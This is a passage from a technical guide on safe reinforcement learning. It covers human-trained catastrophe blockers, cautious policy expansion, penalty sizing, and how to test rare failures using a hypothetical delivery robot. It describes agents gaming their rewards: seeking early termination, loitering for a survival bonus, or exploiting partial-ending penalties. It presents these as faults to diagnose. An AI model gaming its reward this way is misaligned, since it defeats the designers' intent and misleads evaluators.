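In *Pong*, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples, so collecting them took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it made only about one attempt in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days.

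Suppose that once in every 1,000 trips, or 30,000 steps, the delivery robot is about to have a corridor fall that a person could prevent. At the same speed, collecting 120 examples would take 33 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges, would take at least a year.

If the penalty quickly teaches the agent to avoid catastrophes, the blocker becomes harder to train, because the agent stops providing examples of actions to block. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the person is watching. Withholding the penalty until the blocker has enough examples might have a similar effect.

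**Some catastrophes have to be blocked long before they happen.** All three experiments used only events that the agent could avoid at the last moment, such as by moving the paddle up just before it entered the forbidden zone. When the agent loses a point in *Pong*, the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. A person would need skill at the game, as well as quick reactions, to recognise that mistake. The delivery robot's overseer would likewise have to step in before the robot reached a state it couldn't recover from. The environment also has to be slow enough for a person to react. The researchers made this possible by slowing the games down, which can't be done with a falling robot.

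### Widening a safe policy

A designer who already has a safe but mediocre policy can let the agent improve it gradually. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published a method of this kind in May 2026. It starts with an approximate model of how the system moves and draws many possible versions of the real dynamics from it. For each episode, it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward that meets two conditions:

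- its expected safety cost stays below the limit, with a small margin, in every sampled version;
- it visits enough situations where the model is uncertain.

New data narrow the range of plausible dynamics, and the algorithm adjusts the sampled versions to fit. Policies that looked dangerous in some versions may then become acceptable, so the agent can try faster or more direct movements. When no safe policy would provide enough new information, the algorithm stops exploring and keeps the safe policy with the highest expected reward.

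The safety proof assumes that the designer knows a bound on the error in the starting model, and that at least one policy stays safely within the cost limit under every version of the dynamics this error allows. It also assumes that random disturbances are normally distributed. Under these conditions, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, including the first.

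This does not rule out catastrophes. If the limit is one fall per 1,000 trips, a robot that makes 1,000 training trips may still fall once on average. The proof is also hard to apply literally. At least one sampled version must match the real dynamics to within:

ζ < σ·Δ / (√n·T²·c_max)

Here σ is the size of the random disturbances, Δ is the starting policy's safety margin, n is the number of values that describe the state, T is the episode length and c_max is the maximum cost per step. Suppose the delivery robot's state consists of four distances, its disturbances are about 1 centimetre, its margin is one fall per 1,000 trips and its episodes last 200 steps. With a cost of 1 for a fall, ζ must be below about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom.

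The experiments used far fewer samples than such a match would require. The method used 30 sampled versions in two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and stayed within its limits throughout training in all five runs. When the researchers enforced the limit only on the model's average prediction, the agent broke it in both tasks. This result supports checking every sampled version, although the main experiments drew their samples in a way that the proof does not cover.

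A test on a real race car used five neural networks instead, and the researchers describe this version as a heuristic without the theoretical guarantee. The car made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. Before the method took over, a safe but slow policy collected 25,000 steps of real driving, or about seven minutes. In each of three runs of 75 further episodes, the method earned more reward than the starting policy and kept its cost within the limit. Using only the average estimate led to higher costs. The cost measured energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres.

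The method fails if the starting knowledge is wrong, and collecting that knowledge can be dangerous. In further simulated tests, the initial data came from a policy that may have been unsafe. Any catastrophes in those data count toward the total harm from training, even if none happen afterwards.

The method can also miss a good policy that it cannot reach safely. Its proof compares the result only with policies reachable through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose the delivery robot is safe if it stays at the dock or crosses a narrow ledge fast, but falls at every speed in between. The algorithm then has no safe way to work up to the fast crossing.

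### When a large penalty is still necessary

SMBPO still needs a sufficiently large penalty, because nothing else stops the agent from falling when that earns more reward. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. Training in an ordinary simulator also requires a large enough penalty if the designer puts the danger into the reward. SPiDR uses a cost limit instead of a catastrophe penalty.

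A reliable blocker makes the large penalty unnecessary. If the delivery robot tries to drive over the stairs and the blocker moves it back, the robot gains nothing and loses at least 0.1 for the wasted step. A small extra penalty may be enough to discourage further attempts. But if the designer plans to remove the blocker later, the penalty has to be large enough to deter the robot on its own.

Removing the blocker is risky even after the agent has learned from a large penalty. Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained *Pong* agent still attempted the catastrophe, with the blocker in place to stop it:

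| How the agent chooses | Attempts per 1,000 episodes while learning continues | Attempts per 1,000 episodes after learning stops |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 12 | 3 |
| Always the most likely action | 79 | 0 |

The agent stopped attempting catastrophes only when the researchers turned off both learning and random choice. While it was still learning, its probability of taking a catastrophic action at a dangerous moment drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. The blocker therefore needs to stay in place until the policy is frozen.

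Vignola and colleagues replace the catastrophe penalty with a cost limit, but in their pendulum and cart experiments the planner still uses a fixed penalty. It adds up the amounts by which a plan exceeds the limit across the sampled versions, multiplies the total by a fixed weight, and subtracts the result from the plan's score. If a plan gains 5 points by exceeding the limit by 0.1 in one version, the weight has to be above 50 to rule it out. Too small a weight causes the same problem as too small a C, except that the designer can check the plan against the limit before the robot moves.

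## Testing whether the trained agent is safe, timid or seeking the end

A trained agent with no recorded failures may be safe or avoiding its task, or it may not have been tested enough. Whoever decides whether to accept it can usually find out which, but not from its average return alone.

### What to record

The tester should freeze the agent and let it choose actions as it will in service, because both continued learning and random choice changed how often Saunders and colleagues' *Pong* agent attempted a catastrophe. For every test episode, the log should contain:

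- the cause of the ending, which for the delivery robot is a delivery, a fall, a decision to stay at the dock or the time limit (Gymnasium's "terminated" flag is the same for a delivery and a fall);
- the number of steps;
- the task return, which leaves out the catastrophe penalty and any survival bonus;
- whether a catastrophe happened, so that the tester can report a count and the number of episodes behind it;
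- the agent's value estimates at the start and at a few fixed states near danger, such as the top of the stairs.

If a person or a safety filter can step in, the log should also include each intervention. Knox and colleagues give the example of California, which requires developers of self-driving cars to report the distance driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver takes over more often, which lowers the distance per disengagement but may raise the distance per collision, so the two figures are more informative together.

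The average return hides most of this. Suppose three robots each make 1,010 test trips with C at 1,000:

| Robot | Deliveries | Falls | Average task return | Average return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the corridor | 1,003 | 7 | 6.93 | 0 |
| Takes the stairs | 1,001 | 9 | 8.91 | 0 |

One robot is useless and the other two fall often, but all three have the same average return. A short test can be even more misleading. On the original stairs, where a robot falls on average once in 100 trips, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 trips without a fall. Its average return would then be 9, higher than the 7 of a corridor robot that also had no falls.

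Testers still need to log the full return to find out why an agent behaves badly. Of eight driving publications that Knox and colleagues judged to have added guidance to the reward, only three reported the return of the trained policies. Most of the eight compared policies on other measures, which made it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from the reward.

### Matching the signs to a fault

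The table shows what each fault would look like in the delivery robot's log.

| Fault | How episodes end | Length | Task return | Value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | deliveries, with more falls than the operator accepts | 10 steps, by the stairs | about 8.9 | higher for the stairs than the corridor |
| Timid | at the dock | 0 steps | 0 | below 0 for both routes |
| Termination-seeking | falls soon after the start | shorter as training goes on | just below 0 | higher for falling than for going on |
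| Loitering for a survival bonus | time limit | 200 steps | −20 | higher for wandering than for delivering |
| Unstable value learning | a mix that changes between saved versions | erratic | erratic | sudden jumps, often after a fall |

Some of these signs are easy to confuse. Clumsy robots and termination-seeking robots both fall soon after the start, but with practice a clumsy robot's episodes should get longer, while a termination-seeking robot's get shorter. The task return should leave out the survival bonus, because including it makes a robot that loiters look successful. A robot may be timid because the penalty is badly chosen or because its estimates are wrong, and the log alone may not show which.

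Comparing the value estimate at the start with the average return that follows can also show whether the agent has learned the risk of a catastrophe. At C = 1,000, a corridor robot that has learned well should have an estimate of about 6 at the dock. If the estimate is 7, the robot has learned what a delivery is worth but not that it sometimes falls. Its route may look sensible, but the penalty is not the reason it takes that route. The comparison has to use the same discount factor as training.

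Partial endings, such as those in CaT, can produce a form of termination-seeking without short episodes. *CaT* avoided negative rewards for this reason. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains that the problem is likely in practice because designers often penalize quantities that are physically linked to the limits. For example, a movement that breaks a torque limit may also incur a penalty for effort. If the effort penalty is 2 and the breach raises δ to 0.25, the agent loses only 1.5. At δ = 1, it loses nothing, however great the effort. A tester should therefore check whether breaches tend to happen on the steps with the largest ordinary penalties. To avoid the problem, the 2026 paper replaces each such penalty with a bounded, nonnegative reward for the desired behaviour.

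### Scoring a hand-written policy

When an agent behaves badly, the designer needs to know whether to change the reward or the training. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, describes a test that can usually settle this. His example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off and receives a reward of −1,000 for a crash. If its landings are worse than a human pilot's, the designer scores both under the same reward:

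- If the pilot's score is higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better behaviour.
- If the pilot's score is the same or lower, the reward is wrong.

The reference policy does not have to be optimal. It only has to be clearly better than what the agent does, so a simple hand-written program will often be enough. For the delivery robot, the program could follow the corridor at a fixed speed. If it falls on 1 trip in 1,000, the comparison with a trained robot that never leaves the dock is:

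| C | Hand-written corridor policy | Trained robot at the dock | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.99 | 0 | training |
| 10,000 | −3.01 | 0 | reward |

The two docked robots behave identically, but the designer should fix the training when C = 1,000 and either the reward or the corridor when C = 10,000.

In his Stanford lecture *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng first checks whether the agent does well in simulation but badly on the real machine. If it does, the problem is in the simulator. Comparing the two policies makes sense only after the tester has ruled this out.

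The score also has to include rare falls. At C = 10,000, a tester who runs the hand-written policy for 100 trips has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. Its average would then be 7, and the tester would wrongly blame training. It is safer to estimate the fall rate, q, separately and calculate the return:

7 − (10 + C)·q

With C at 10,000, this is positive only if the robot falls on fewer than 1 trip in 1,430.

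Discounting can also change which policy scores higher. At C = 6,800, the corridor policy's return is 0.19 without discounting but about −0.22 with γ = 0.99. If the robot trained with that discount factor, staying at the dock was the correct choice under its reward. When the two policies' scores are close, it also helps to run both from the same starting conditions and compare the results pair by pair. In a lecture on evaluating reinforcement learning, Wu (2024) shows that such pairing can make a difference between two methods clearer.

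A good result for the hand-written policy does not prove that the reward is right, because the test compares only two policies. At C = 100, the corridor policy earns 6.89 and easily beats a docked robot, so the tester would conclude that training is at fault. But taking the stairs earns 7.9, so a designer who repaired the training would get a robot that takes the stairs. The tester should also score the behaviours the designer fears, such as taking the stairs, falling at once and wandering until the time limit.

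Knox and colleagues suggest a similar check for a single bad habit. The tester takes a recorded episode, changes it as little as possible to remove the habit, and scores both versions. Suppose the robot cuts across the top of the stairs and saves 4 steps, worth 0.4 points. With C at 1,000, the shortcut raises the expected score unless it adds at least 1 fall in 2,500 trips. If the operator finds that risk too high, the reward is wrong, even though the recorded episode ended in a delivery.

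### What a clean record proves

If each trip ends in a fall with probability q, the chance of n trips without a fall is (1 − q)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when n·q is about 3. After n clean trips, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall rate is therefore about:

3/n

Medical researchers use this *rule of three* when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment never causes them.

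After 3,000 clean trips, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The table shows how little such a record says about rates below that.

| True fall rate | Chance of 3,000 trips without a fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

A robot that completes 3,000 test trips without a fall could still fall almost 50 times a year if it makes 50,000 trips a year. The acceptable fall rate depends on the harm from each fall, so the operator should set that rate before choosing the number of test trips. Showing that the robot falls no more than 5 times per 1,000 trips takes 600 test trips without a fall, while showing that it falls no more than once per 100,000 takes 300,000. A single fall in 3,000 test trips raises the upper limit on the robot's fall rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

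The rule also applies to the hand-written policy if its fall rate is unknown. At C = 1,000, the policy would need about 430 trips without a fall to show that it beats staying at the dock. At C = 10,000, it would need about 4,300.

These figures assume independent trips under the conditions the robot will meet in service. If neither the simulator nor the policy has any randomness, 3,000 trips from the same start count as only one trial. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. If only 150 of the 3,000 trips were on wet floors, the upper limit for wet floors is 1 in 50. The same paper notes that the rule can give a much higher rate than the true one for an event that nobody has seen, so the limit is not an estimate of the true rate.

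Choosing among saved versions of an agent can also make a clean record misleading. Suppose a designer tests 20 versions for 1,000 trips each, and every version falls on average once in 1,000 trips. About seven will have no falls during testing. The designer needs to test the chosen version on new trips before using the rule, and to restart the count after any further training.

### Searching for failures

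Random testing is very slow when failures are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. A typical agent, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would have needed to run more episodes than were used in training to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall.

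Choosing the starting conditions sped up the search for failures. The final agent failed too rarely to show which starts were dangerous, so the testers used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. They then drew many possible starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

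| Task | Typical episodes to find a failure at random | Typical episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. The method relies on earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final one, which they may not do if the designer raised C during training and the robot changed routes.

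A simpler method is to test the agent from the starting conditions that led to failures in training. This often found failures faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those conditions and still failed from others.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the direct prediction of failure with a learned model of the whole episode. From a proposed start, the model generates several possible episodes, including the agent's actions, and estimates how likely each is to end in failure. The tester then runs the riskiest-looking starts in the simulator. Each method could propose 50 starts, and Xu and colleagues counted only failures not already in the training records.

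| Task | Failure rate on ordinary starts | New failures with the imagined episodes | New failures with the best competing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving | 12.8% | 12.2 | 6.8 |

These are averages over ten runs. Random testing found 0.5 new failures in the parking task. The new method's lead over its best competitor was not statistically significant for the humanoid.

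Xu and colleagues also checked the training records by running the final agent from the same starts. In the driving task, the outcome changed for 518 of 5,162 starts, 291 of them from a pass to a failure. A tester should therefore not count a success from training as evidence about the finished agent.

Both methods need the training records, which someone who receives only a finished agent may not have. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) uses knowledge of the task instead. Lin, Meng and Zheng object to searches that follow low rewards, because a well-trained agent's rewards may not guide the search. In Cart-Pole, every successful test has the same return. Their method starts with the conditions that a person would expect to be hardest, such as a high initial speed, and then spreads further tests evenly over the remaining possibilities,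 because an agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. On their benchmarks, this reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random testing.

For the delivery robot, the first tests might use a heavy load, a wet floor or a start beside the stairs. But if the falls in the corridor are pure chance and no start is riskier than another, searching over starts will find falls no faster than random testing.

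### Why a search does not give a failure rate

In the parking task, about 29 per cent of the starts chosen by the search led to new failures, although the agent failed on only 1.4 per cent of ordinary starts. The first figure measures how well the search finds failures, so treating it as the agent's failure rate would make the agent look more dangerous whenever the search improved.

A tester can recover the true rate only by knowing how much more often the test used each kind of start than normal service would. Suppose 1 per cent of the robot's trips are on wet floors, but the tester makes half of 1,000 trips wet. The robot falls 20 times in the wet and never in the dry. The raw rate is 2 per cent, but the estimate for normal service is:

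0.01 × 20/500 + 0.99 × 0/500 = 0.0004

This is 1 fall in 2,500 trips. But 500 dry trips without a fall are consistent with a fall rate on dry floors of up to 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. Dry trips make up nearly all of normal service, so the overall rate could be about 16 times the estimate. Extra tests on wet floors would not reduce this uncertainty.

Uesato and colleagues use the same correction, and their predictor sets how often the tester uses each start. For the humanoid, their method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. This 34-fold reduction is far smaller than the roughly 3,000-fold reduction for finding one failure, because estimating the rate requires the tester to cover every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find. If the predictor wrongly gives a dangerous start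 a low risk, a short test will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. A search that runs only the highest-scoring starts has no known sampling probabilities, so this correction cannot turn its results into a rate.

### Results that should end the use of a penalty

One bad agent is not a reason to give up on the penalty, since the training may be at fault. But some results suggest that adjusting C again will not help:

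- Every value of C large enough to stop the reckless behaviour gives a lower score to an acceptable hand-written policy than to doing nothing.
- Repeated training runs with the same C produce both reckless and timid agents, and better exploration or more stable value learning does not fix this.
- Small changes to the ordinary rewards keep moving the agent from one fault to the other.
- The operator has to meet a fixed failure rate, and the agent's measured rate jumps from above it to far below it as C rises.

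According to *CSPO*, penalty methods often need large or problem-specific weights, which can make training updates noisier and the agent too cautious.

The designer then has to choose what kind of constraint to use. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares two alternatives to a fixed penalty in a controller for heating and cooling. One adjusts the penalty's weight during training to hold the violation to a limit, but only on average. The other uses a model at every step to predict whether an action will meet the requirement, and if not, changes the action before it takes effect.

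This difference matters for the earlier version of the delivery robot that falls on 1 corridor trip in 125, where no value of C makes the corridor the best choice. Limiting falls to an average of 8 per 1,000 trips would not make it the best choice either. The robot could meet that limit by taking the stairs on 80 per cent of trips and staying at the dock on the rest, which would earn 7.12 points per trip, compared with 6.92 for always taking the corridor. To make the robot take the corridor, the designer has to block the stairs. An average limit is suitable if the operator accepts a certain number of falls, however the robot distributes them.
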